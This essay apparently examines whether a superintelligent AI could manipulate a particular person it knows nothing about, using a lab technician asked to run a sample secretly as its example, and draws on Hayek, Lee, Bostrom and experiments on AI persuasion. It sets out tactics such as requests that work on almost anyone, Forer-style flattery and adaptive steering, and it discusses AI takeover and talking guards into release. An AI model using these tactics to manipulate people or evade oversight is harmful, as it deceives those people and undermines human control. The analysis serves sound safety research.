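# Could a superintelligence manipulate people it knows nothing particular about?

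## What the question asks

Some accounts of how advanced AI could end in catastrophe include a step in which the system persuades a person to help it. In a simple version, an AI system tries to get a particular laboratory technician to do it a favour, such as running an unscheduled sample and keeping quiet about it. It can send her messages, and it has learned from an enormous amount of writing about human beings, but it has no information about her except that she is human. The question is whether it can persuade her.

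This worry appears in official assessments, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which lists helping systems evade human oversight among the possible harms of AI manipulation. Critics of the scenario reply that influencing a particular person depends on knowing her history, relationships and circumstances, and that intelligence alone does not provide this knowledge. The two sides disagree about how much people differ in what moves them, what personal data adds when an AI does the persuading, and whether the scenario depends on this particular technician or would work as well with any other.

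A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As far as anyone knows, no such system exists, so every relevant experiment has used a weaker one, usually a chatbot talking to paid survey participants. Part of the dispute is how far those results apply to a superintelligence.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether by fair means or not. Manipulation is the kind of persuasion that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness, and that the person would probably resist if they saw how it worked. If the system shows the technician a genuine fault report and she reruns a test because of it, the system has persuaded her without manipulating her. Forging the report would make it manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar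 and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) draws roughly the same boundary, treating manipulation as the part of persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation because everyday examples suggest different definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main proposals by what they treat as essential to it. Some accounts say that manipulation bypasses conscious reasoning, which fits a hidden framing effect but not nagging, since the victim is fully aware of being nagged. Others treat it as trickery, the planting of a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. These explain Iago's manipulation of Othello well but have trouble with emotional blackmail, which need not involve a trick. A third kind of account treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, which covers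 nagging and emotional blackmail but not quiet deception.

The working definition above joins trickery and pressure with an "or", more or less as the philosopher Joel Rudinow did in 1978. It covers most cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of his book on manipulation, Shlomo Cohen reviews the failed attempts to define the concept and comes to suspect that no definition will capture it.

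People usually assume that a manipulator intends to manipulate, but it is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) holds that any definition of manipulation depends on intent, incentives, covertness and harm. *Artificial Influence* (2023) leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion, because a system may change beliefs that its designers never set out to change. The technician's case mostly avoids this problem, because the story stipulates that the system has a goal.

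The line between honest persuasion and manipulation matters a great deal for ethics and law, but rather less for whether the technician runs the sample. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concedes that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, because ordinary conversations mix honest argument with other things. Akbulut and colleagues tested the difference directly by giving Google's Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal in conversations with people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition they told it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt and fear; in another they left the method open and told it not to deceive. When the topic was public policy, 30.3% of its responses contained such cues in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, but the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people the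 model influenced. On money and health, the instruction to manipulate did help on some measures of belief. Manipulative methods can therefore make a difference, but most experiments measure honest and manipulative persuasion together, so "persuasion" is the safer word for what they show.

### What the system could know

"Knows nothing about her" can mean several things, because there are four levels at which the system might know something useful:

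- People in general. They tend to return favours, and they find it awkward to refuse a polite request. There is some evidence that patients choose an operation more readily on hearing of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate.
- A group or type. Laboratory technicians work to a schedule that someone else draws up, and many of them get urgent requests from people they have never met.
- The individual. This technician missed a promotion last spring and thinks her supervisor took credit for her work.
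- The individual's situation. She trusts the colleague at the next bench and distrusts head office. She can release a sample on her own authority, but shipping one takes a second signature.

General psychological knowledge is about people in general, so it applies even to someone the system has never met. Person-specific knowledge consists of facts about one individual, including her relationships and her position. Local knowledge is broader. It is knowledge of particular circumstances, held by the people on the spot, so if she works in a laboratory, it includes facts about the laboratory as well as about her. The term comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee has used the idea in arguments about AI.

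Many facts about the situation aren't psychological. A system could predict the technician's moods perfectly and still waste its one request on a cabinet her badge doesn't open.

Tactics also differ in how much they require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its entry on manipulation with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans, and lists ten tactics he could use. Nagging requires only a way of reaching her. Exaggerating the advantages of his preferred option requires knowing about the option but hardly anything about Tonya. Persuading her that her friends will scorn her is harder without some idea of who they are, and exploiting a fear requires finding out what she is afraid of. Threatening to withdraw his friendship works only if she already values it, which depends on their relationship rather than on what he knows. The claim that manipulation requires personal knowledge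 is therefore probably true of some tactics and false of others.

Microtargeting means choosing among messages based on the recipient's recorded traits, such as age, party or personality, so it works mostly at the level of the group. Personalization means fitting a message to information about the individual recipient. *Online manipulation*, a chapter in a collection edited by Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk, treats personalization as an "aggravating factor", which can make manipulation more effective or more harmful but isn't what makes it manipulation.

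The question also depends on when the system learns about a person. "All it knows is that she is human" describes the moment before the first message. Ten messages later, she may have mentioned the supervisor, the promotion and the second signature. Experiments on personalization can easily blur this distinction. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave some chatbots each participant's starting opinion and a short written explanation of it. The other chatbots got neither, but participants could still tell them what they thought during the conversation, which averaged seven turns and nine minutes across the experiments. The comparison isolates the value of knowledge held beforehand, but it does not show how well a persuader would do if it never learned anything.

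The closest case to that in the same experiments is a fixed message, whose author learns nothing from the reader. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written, and conversation with the newer GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Some of that advantage may come from learning about the person during the conversation, but a conversation also has room for more arguments, and the design does not separate the two effects.

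### What the system could be trying to do

People debating this question often conflate four tasks. A system might try to shift average opinion, such as by making technicians on average slightly more willing to take instructions from software. It might look for anyone willing to help, by writing to thousands of laboratories and working with whoever answers. It might try to change one particular person's opinion. Or it might try to get one particular person to take a personal risk, such as breaking a rule when she would lose her job if caught.

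Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A persuader that fails 99 times in 100 will probably fail with a single named technician, but it could still find a volunteer if it can keep asking and the people who refuse don't raise the alarm. Changing someone's opinion also may not change what they do. The technician might come to agree that the sample ought to be run and still not run it, because she isn't willing to risk her job over it.

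### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with a common design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign some of them to talk with a persuader and the rest to a control group, whose members typically chat about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so if their final ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the persuader is the likely cause. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp).

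Suppose 500 people talk with the persuader and another 500 form a control group. Average agreement starts at 50 in both groups, then rises to 61 among those who talked with the persuader and to 52 in the control group. The effect is 9 percentage points, because we subtract the 2-point rise that occurred without anyone trying to persuade the control group from the 11-point rise in the other group.

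An average of 9 could mean that the conversation moved everybody by 9 points, or that it moved 15 people in every hundred by 60 points and the other 85 not at all. We can't tell which from the average, because each participant goes through only one of the two conditions and nobody sees how they would have answered in the other. Results like this are direct evidence about shifting average opinion, but much weaker evidence about a named technician.

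The best current figures show the same gap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders on questions of British policy, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters moved people by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Those averages are striking, but of the people who initially opposed the statement and then talked with an AI, 48% ended up supporting it. An AI that needed to persuade one particular opponent would therefore have failed slightly more often than not, even though nothing was at stake except a rating on a screen.

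The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when the team went back to participants five to ten months later. That doesn't matter if the technician only has to run one sample this afternoon, but it does if a helper has to stay loyal for a year.

When the outcome is an action, a percentage point means something different. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, or about 13 extra signatures for every hundred people. In the last experiment Hackenburg and colleagues ran in 2026, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, so each percentage point of the bonus was a penny. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

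Those are real actions, but they take little effort, and an AI's effect on opinion is a poor guide to its effect on them. The petition research found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to choose between two fictitious food supplements. The model instructed to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the comparison condition did, but the researchers detected no difference in how many people would give up part of a bonus to try the product. The comparison condition was a set of information cards arguing for the same side, rather than a neutral chat, so the results measure the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided reading material and can't be compared directly with the figures above.

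None of these experiments asked anyone to risk a job, and in the 2026 contest with human experts, the persuaders and the people they talked to were strangers. The standard design tests least well the task that matters most in the technician's case, which is getting one named person to take a personal risk.

### Four positions

There are four main positions on the technician's case. The first is that manipulating a particular person takes local knowledge, which a system does not acquire merely by being intelligent. The second is that people are enough alike for a deep general understanding of them to suffice. This fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's inclusion of social manipulation among the powers of a superintelligence. The third grants that the particular facts matter but holds that a capable system could easily get them, from records or from the technician herself. The fourth is that people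 are hard to manipulate whatever anyone knows about them, so even a complete file on the technician would not help the system much.

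## The case that manipulation needs local knowledge

The idea that a system needs local knowledge to influence a particular person comes from an old argument about economic planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) responds to economists who thought a central authority could plan a whole economy. Hayek argues that no planner ever has the necessary information, because it is scattered among separate people in pieces that are often incomplete or contradictory. He grants that a planner who did know everyone's preferences and every available resource would face only a problem of logic.

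Hayek distinguishes scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A committee of well-chosen experts could perhaps hold the best scientific knowledge, but it couldn't know which machine is standing idle this week or which surplus stock would cover a gap in supplies. One of his examples is a shipper who uses such local knowledge to make a living filling half-empty tramp steamers. Hayek also mentions in passing that people learn "knowledge of people" on the job, and this matters most for the technician.

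The planner can't simply collect all this knowledge, partly because it goes out of date. A firm keeps running because when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in at once. Hayek also thinks that this kind of knowledge is lost in statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. He concludes that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision.

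Hayek wrote little about motives in the 1945 essay. He came closer to them in a 1964 article, in a passage quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021). He argued that commands from the centre can't improve a spontaneous order, because only the individuals know the circumstances "which make them do what they do". Applied to one person instead of an economy, this is nearly the critics' claim about the technician.

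But Hayek's best-known example partly supports the opposite view. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of people use less of it, although months of investigation couldn't establish who they all are. Each buyer supplies the local knowledge by working out where he can do without tin. The example shows that shifting a crowd's average behavior in a predictable direction takes very little local knowledge. A named individual is still as hard to influence as before, because a higher price can't make a particular buyer cut back if he has good reasons to pay more.

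### Lee's argument against AI takeover

In November 2023, Timothy B. Lee used Hayek's argument to dispute fears of an AI takeover in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He thinks computer chess has misled people. In chess, both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple and deterministic, so better algorithms and more computing power always produce a stronger program. Translating a document or running an organisation is different, because knowledge matters at least as much as computing power. Knowledge also doesn't transfer freely between subjects, so knowing a lot about French literature won't help a system design a rocket.

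Lee thinks more reading doesn't solve this either. A physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks won't get far beyond it by reading another 180, since they mostly repeat what she knows. Going further takes experiments, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a light-bulb filament. Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every cognitive task. But he rejects the idea of a single system that masters everything quickly enough to take over, because much of the knowledge it would need is in the "brains and private databases" of millions of people and organisations.

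The contrast with chess is weaker than Lee suggests. A reader commenting on Understanding AI pointed out that AlphaStar beats almost all humans at StarCraft, a video game in which players must reason about what they can't see. So missing information doesn't limit a program to human-level performance. But AlphaStar learned by playing other versions of itself under fixed rules, and no program could practice manipulating one particular laboratory technician thousands of times.

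The conclusion of Lee's essay depends on how persuasive a system could be, which the essay doesn't discuss. Lee doubts that a system could build exotic weapons partly because it would need a great deal of human help, and people won't help unless they understand what they are doing and why. A sufficiently persuasive system would overcome that obstacle. Another reader asked what would stop an AI from persuading the people who hold the knowledge. The reply, which appears to be Lee's, was that an AI could persuade people but not much faster than a human could, and that an organisation would notice if a stranger began asking its staff oddly specific questions. The reader then asked whether large organisations have been especially good at resisting phishing.

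A further reply, also apparently Lee's, says that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the persuader and meet face to face, which leaves an AI with no friends at a huge disadvantage. The 2026 contest in which AI out-persuaded human experts doesn't settle this, because the experts were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade and also had to communicate by text.

Lee returned to the knowledge argument in 2026, when the magazine Asterisk interviewed him and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR. The interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, was about when AI systems could keep themselves going if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within 10 years, while Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years below 10%. Most of his reasons now concern hardware, such as robot hands and the cost of repairs, but one concerns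 knowledge. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting production might take decades, because so much of what the workers know is tacit, meaning that they can't easily put it into words.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that tacit knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a generally intelligent system could relearn a lot of it by trial and error. Lee agreed that people will be pushing in this direction. Neither answer applies well to the technician, because nobody has much commercial reason to train a model on what persuades one employee, and a failed attempt to manipulate her may end with a call to her supervisor.

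The interview doesn't overturn Lee's view, but it shifts the emphasis from what an AI knows to whether people would obey it. Lee accepts that an AI could one day run a whole society by directing willing people through earpieces, well before robots could replace them. The AI in that scenario already knows enough to give the orders, but he doesn't think people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't. Persuasion doesn't come up in the interview either.

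### From knowledge to persuasion

To get from Hayek and Lee to the conclusion that a superintelligence couldn't reliably manipulate the technician, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. Her response to a request depends heavily on particular facts about her and her situation.
2. The system doesn't have those facts.
3. It can't infer them from what it knows about people in general.
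4. It can't find them out in time without giving itself away.
5. No available request would be likely to work on her whatever the facts turned out to be.

Premise 1 is clearly true of her situation. If shipping a sample takes a second signature, charming her isn't enough. The premise is less clearly true of her psychology. The answer there depends on how much people differ in what moves them, and some tactics, such as nagging, hardly depend on the victim's character.

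Premise 2 holds at the start of the technician's case because the story stipulates it, but elsewhere it will often be false. Lee's "brains and private databases" are different kinds of obstacle. A system could buy or steal a copy of a database, but it would have to question or observe a person. The technician herself may not know some of what the system would need to learn, such as what would get her to break a rule.

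Hayek supports premise 4 less than one might expect. In a 1952 passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), he says that a merchant's special knowledge consists of particular circumstances or "perhaps, a technique of ascertaining those circumstances" in his field. Such a technique is a general skill, and a capable system might be very good at it. It could, for instance, ask the technician about her work. Hayek shows that nobody can gather all the local knowledge in an economy, which doesn't imply that nobody can gather enough about one person.

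That leaves the premises about inference and about requests that work on almost anyone, and these take longer to assess.

### Can intelligence replace the missing facts?

There is a fairly exact way to state what intelligence can and can't do here. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error of any prediction into two parts. Let Y be the outcome, X everything the predictor knows about the person, and f(X) the prediction. Then:

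E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among people the predictor cannot tell apart, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error. The last term is learning error, the distance between the prediction and the true average for those people. A better reasoner can shrink the learning error, at best to zero, but only a change in the task, such as adding facts to X, can shrink the irreducible error.

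Suppose 40% of technicians would agree to a certain request, and a superintelligence knows nothing about a particular technician except her job. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, its best possible forecast for her is 0.4, with an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A survey researcher who knows the 40% figure can predict her answer just as well.

How large is the irreducible part for real people? The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, ran as an open contest. They drew on a study that had followed thousands of families since the birth of a child in a large American city around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at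 age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's grit
- eviction of the household
- material hardship in the household
- whether the main caregiver lost a job
- whether the main caregiver took part in job training

Contestants built their models using the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept back the rest for scoring, so a model couldn't do well by memorising the answers. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions, many using machine learning.

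The score was a version of R², on which 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners. The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that cleverer methods wouldn't have helped much.

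Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed, and much of what they heard was the kind of local knowledge Hayek described. One girl's father had died after the last survey. Another child did better than expected partly because an elderly neighbour used to get her ready for school, which no variable recorded. A third had said in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers, which put her in the same category as children whose mothers were merely distant. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

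This is good support for the premise that general knowledge doesn't yield the particular facts, but it applies imperfectly to the technician. The contestants were predicting six years ahead, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest that prediction may work much better over a very short period, such as a day. The system only has to predict how she will answer a message this afternoon. The contest also took place in 2017 and used survey answers, and other data may reveal more. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that language models predicted these outcomes from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment did. The models still needed something the person had written.

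A larger difference is that a manipulator can telephone a family and try to change the outcome, while the contestants could only forecast it.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Some things may be unpredictable however much anyone knows. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this puts limits on some abilities that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Its examples are chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. This is why weather forecasts become useless after about 10 days.

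Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown roughly 240 million times (5¹²), so an error the size of an atom has become one the size of the disk. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would let us predict only about four more bounces. Heninger and Johnson suggest that if human behaviour is partly hard to predict in this way, a superintelligence might find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over someone.

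AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong version of the claim that a person is a chaotic system "clearly false", because we can predict some of what people do long in advance. But it argues that some processes in the brain are probably chaotic some of the time. Single neurons can behave chaotically, and so can the retina when a light flashes more than 15 times a second. Recordings from the whole brain are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal activity is chaotic. The page concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a brain.

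Manipulating the technician requires much less than knowing her exact brain state. The system only needs her to run the sample, and a vast number of brain states lead to that action. If she usually clears her queue before lunch, she will probably do so whatever her exact brain state was at nine o'clock.

Another problem with the argument, as the forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out, is that it would rule out things people already do. People live in the same chaotic world, yet they make plans that work and manipulate each other. If the technician's supervisor can regularly talk her into staying late, chaos in her brain evidently doesn't prevent it. This also distinguishes the chaos argument from Hayek's. The people around her have local knowledge that the system lacks, but chaos makes the future equally hard for all of them to predict, so it can't explain why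 her friends would have an advantage.

Another reply, from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, is that a good pinball player steers the ball towards parts of the table where the next shot is manageable, without predicting its whole path. By Heninger's figure, an error grows fivefold with each bounce, so 1 millimetre becomes 125 millimetres after three bounces if nobody intervenes. If a player could remove 90% of the error after every bounce, it would fall to 0.5 millimetres after the first and 0.25 after the second. Any correction above 80% stops the error from growing, and the player needs to look only one bounce ahead to make it.

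In a conversation with the technician, a system can adjust after every reply, which it can't do if it sends one message and waits. But this steering requires continued contact, as others in the same discussion pointed out. One of them suggested that if an AI had to keep intervening to hold its influence over someone, a nature retreat might be enough to clear the person's mind. Chaos is therefore a poor reason to doubt that the system could get one sample run this afternoon, but a somewhat better reason to doubt that it could keep a helper loyal for a year without staying in touch.

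### Requests that work on almost anyone

Lee raised the problem of missing knowledge with Nick Bostrom in 2023, during a discussion of nanotechnology. Lee expected a system to need years of trial and error to build any. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer would notice how many possible designs there are and choose one that works even if some of its measurements are off. He compared this to Lego, where a brick clicks into place without anyone measuring it. Lee wasn't convinced, because he thinks a good design is about 1% of the way to a working invention.

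The same reply applies to persuasion, and it bears directly on premise 5. If the system doesn't know what the technician is like, it can look for a request that doesn't depend on what she is like. Suppose that half of all technicians resent their employer and half are loyal to it, and that three messages succeed at these (invented) rates:

| Message | Resentful | Loyal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
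| Appeal to a grievance against management | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Appeal to the good name of the laboratory | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |
| Ordinary-looking work order | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system that knew which type it was dealing with would choose the best appeal each time and succeed in 70% of cases. One that didn't know would send the work order and succeed in 50%. The gap of 20 percentage points is a real handicap, but it is far from making manipulation impossible. As the work order shows, a manipulator also chooses what to ask for, and it can favour requests to which most people give the same answer. The forecasting results don't capture this advantage, because forecasters in the Challenge couldn't choose the families' outcomes.

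Whether such a request exists depends on the task. One probably exists for running an unscheduled sample, since technicians routinely follow work orders from strangers. A request to keep quiet about the sample afterwards is much harder to think of, because ordinary work orders don't include secrecy, and one that did would make many technicians suspicious. Without the work order, the uninformed system in the example drops to 42.5%, while the informed one stays at 70%. The case for local knowledge is therefore strongest when the system needs something that no routine request could cover, such as getting the technician to risk her job.

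## The case that general knowledge of people is enough

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of the idea that an AI could use a thorough understanding of people to get its way. Bostrom lists six "superpowers", or sets of skills that would help a system gain power over the world, and expects a full superintelligence to have all of them. One is social manipulation, by which he means modelling people's minds and persuading them. A system with this skill could recruit human supporters, talk the people confining it into letting it out, or persuade a government to adopt a policy.

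Naming the skill doesn't establish how much a system would need to know about a particular guard before using it on him. Someone who thinks it would need to know very little can argue like this:

1. Nearly everyone has the same basic psychology. People want approval, fear losses, dislike awkwardness and judge strangers by a few quick signs.
2. This shared psychology largely determines how a person responds to a message.
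3. A system could learn it in great detail from what millions of people have written and done.
4. So the system could find messages that work on someone it has never met.

The first step is more plausible than it may seem, because people tend to notice how they differ and overlook what they have in common. The technician and her supervisor may have opposite temperaments, but both understand an apology, hate looking incompetent, and assume that a message on the laboratory's own system came from the laboratory. Similarly, a stage magician can fool a hall full of strangers because he knows where people look when he raises one hand.

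The made-up work order that half of technicians obey is a modest example of the last step, and humans came up with it. Nobody knows how much more effective the best possible message would be, because advertisers and con artists have tried only a tiny fraction of possible messages.

I think the second step of the argument is the weakest, because people can share a psychology and still differ in what it acts on.

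Almost everyone can feel shame and wants approval, but what shames the technician depends on her history, and people differ in whose approval they want. A magician avoids this problem because his trick relies on eyesight and attention, which depend much less on a person's history than a decision to keep a secret from an employer. People sometimes cite informal role-plays in which someone playing a confined AI tries to talk a guardian into releasing it, but these are weak evidence about machines because humans play both parts.

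### Descriptions that seem personal

General knowledge can at least make a stranger feel understood. In a demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 of his students a personality questionnaire, and a week later he handed each of them a typed sketch with their name on it. The students rated how well the test had revealed their personality, from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. Forer then told them that they had all received the same thirteen statements, most of which he had taken from an astrology book. These included claims that the reader has a great need for other people's admiration and sometimes has serious doubts about past decisions.

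A system that knows nothing about the technician could use the same method. It might tell her that she takes more care over her work than her managers realise, which many employees believe about themselves. She might mistake this for insight and begin to confide in the system.

But Forer only measured whether people accepted a description, and he didn't ask them to act on it. Unlike people who get a message from an unknown sender, his students also had a good reason to trust the sketch, since they had filled in a questionnaire and their own teacher had apparently interpreted it.

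The method also can't help the system choose between two appeals. Its statements seem personal to everyone because they are true of nearly everyone. If the technician agrees that she sometimes doubts her decisions, the system still doesn't know whether she resents the laboratory or is devoted to it. The effect may help start a conversation, but it doesn't reduce what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error.

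### Steering strangers in simple games

Better evidence comes from experiments in which a program did change what people chose. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), built a program that learned from one group of people how to steer another. The procedure had four steps:

1. People played a simple game, and the researchers recorded their choices.
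2. The researchers trained a neural network on these records to predict a player's next choice from the game so far. This gave them a simulated player.
3. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against the simulated player over and over. It earned a reward when the simulated player did what the researchers wanted.
4. They let the adversary play against new people. After every choice, the first network updated its picture of that person, and the adversary used the picture to plan its next move.

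The third step partly answers the objection that no program could practise on one particular technician thousands of times. The adversary practised on a simulation of people in general, and what it learned carried over to people it had never encountered.

In one game, participants chose 100 times between two squares, either of which might pay out. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to give each square exactly 25 rewards over the whole game, so it couldn't make one pay out more often than the other. Without steering, people would be expected to split their choices about evenly, but the adversary got them to choose its target about 70% of the time. It did this largely by placing the other square's rewards on turns when it expected the participant not to pick that square, so the participant wouldn't see them.

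In the second game, people had to press a key when one symbol appeared and hold back when another did. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, yet people made almost 25% more mistakes than with a random order. In the third, participants repeatedly decided how much money to entrust to a partner, who then chose how much to give back. One version of the adversary played the partner to earn as much as possible, while another played it to make the two players' earnings equal. Each did better at its goal than a partner who returned random amounts.

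These results support the claim that a model of people in general can be used to steer a stranger. They don't show that the general model was enough, because the adversary watched every choice each participant made. It used those choices to guess which square the person was about to ignore, so that it could hide a reward there. A fairer test of general knowledge alone would have the adversary fix all its moves in advance.

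The games also gave the adversary far more control than a persuader normally has. It set every payoff or symbol, and the participants had no colleague to consult and little reason to be suspicious. Even then, the 70% figure is a tendency over many small choices. A plan that needed five independent choices, each with a 70% chance of going as intended, would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

### AI against expert persuaders

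The 2026 contest between AI models and human experts comes closer to ordinary persuasion, because participants discussed real political questions in their own words. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The first three used ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning the Parthenon Marbles.

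The experiments followed the usual design, and the participants didn't learn whether their partner was human. They exchanged messages for two to ten turns and could leave after the second.

The team worked hard to find and prepare good human persuaders. Besides ordinary members of the public, it recruited the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championship level, and 19 professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters each held about five practice conversations before the first experiment. The canvassers received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour, plus cash prizes.

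The AI models beat all of these groups. They led the elite debaters by 4.6 percentage points and the canvassers by about 6. The canvassers moved people by about 7 points, so their long experience on doorsteps didn't make them better than the debaters at persuading by text. In two of the experiments, more people dropped out of the human conversations than the AI ones, but the AI stayed ahead even when the team made pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

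The lead also remained when the team broke the results down by issue and by subgroup of participants. It is therefore unlikely to have come from only one receptive kind of person, though individuals within a subgroup may still have differed widely in their responses.

The models apparently began with little beyond the issue and the side they had to argue. Their instructions, as described, included a strategy of providing information but no profile of the participant. Although the models could learn more from each reply, the contest is good evidence that a persuader can shift strangers' opinions without starting with a profile of each one.

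The AI's lead over human experts is weaker evidence against the case for local knowledge, because the experts had no file on the people they were trying to persuade either. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. A direct test would compare an AI that had never met the technician with the colleague at the next bench.

### Why the AI won

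Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI led because it delivered more information in the time available. This explanation is plainer than the one the argument from shared psychology predicts, which is that the system understands people better than human experts do.

The second experiment tested this by slowing the AI down. One version had to match the debaters' average message length, about 51 words, and average response time, about 92 seconds. The debaters had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at important moments. Coached debaters still did worse than the unrestricted AI, but they could tie with the version that wrote at human speed and length.

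The restriction cut the AI's output from about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views. Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned from it by about 12 points each, and their sense that it understood them by about 7.

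So the contest supports the conclusion that the system doesn't need personal knowledge, but not the usual reason for it, which is that the system would understand human nature unusually well. The models won mainly because they were fast and well informed about pensions and museums. When they had to work at a human pace, they did no better than coached humans, and I would expect them to do better if they had that understanding. A superintelligence might have it, but this experiment can't show what it would add.

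The explanation isn't fully settled. The researchers didn't vary the number of facts separately from everything else, and a persuader who produces 37 claims can also choose them in response to what the other person has just written. The 2025 experiments on the levers of persuasion also suggested information as the explanation, and The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* contrasts it with personalization and psychological tricks. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that instructions to concentrate on information made only some of the models more persuasive. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the strongest and xAI's Grok the weakest.

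If persuasion works mainly by giving people information, it will work better for some requests than others. A system arguing about the state pension age can draw on dozens of relevant facts. Far fewer facts would lead a technician to run an unexplained sample and keep quiet about it, so the system would have to invent some, and she might be able to check them.

### From opinions to donations

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues chose a cause that favored the human canvassers, Save the Children, for which the canvassing firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They compared 18 of the firm's canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. The AI had a roughly threefold advantage over the canvassers because more people donated after talking with it, and those who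 donated gave more.

This is the closest the contest comes to the technician's case, since one general strategy got strangers to give away real money. But they could give at most their £1 bonus. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, doubts that decisions about fractions of a pound reveal much about ordinary donations. When the team gave participants a new £1 several months later, it no longer detected any effect.

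The participants had also agreed to have the conversation and were being paid for it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this removes the hardest part of persuasion, getting someone to listen. He cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or roughly two or three of every thousand people contacted.

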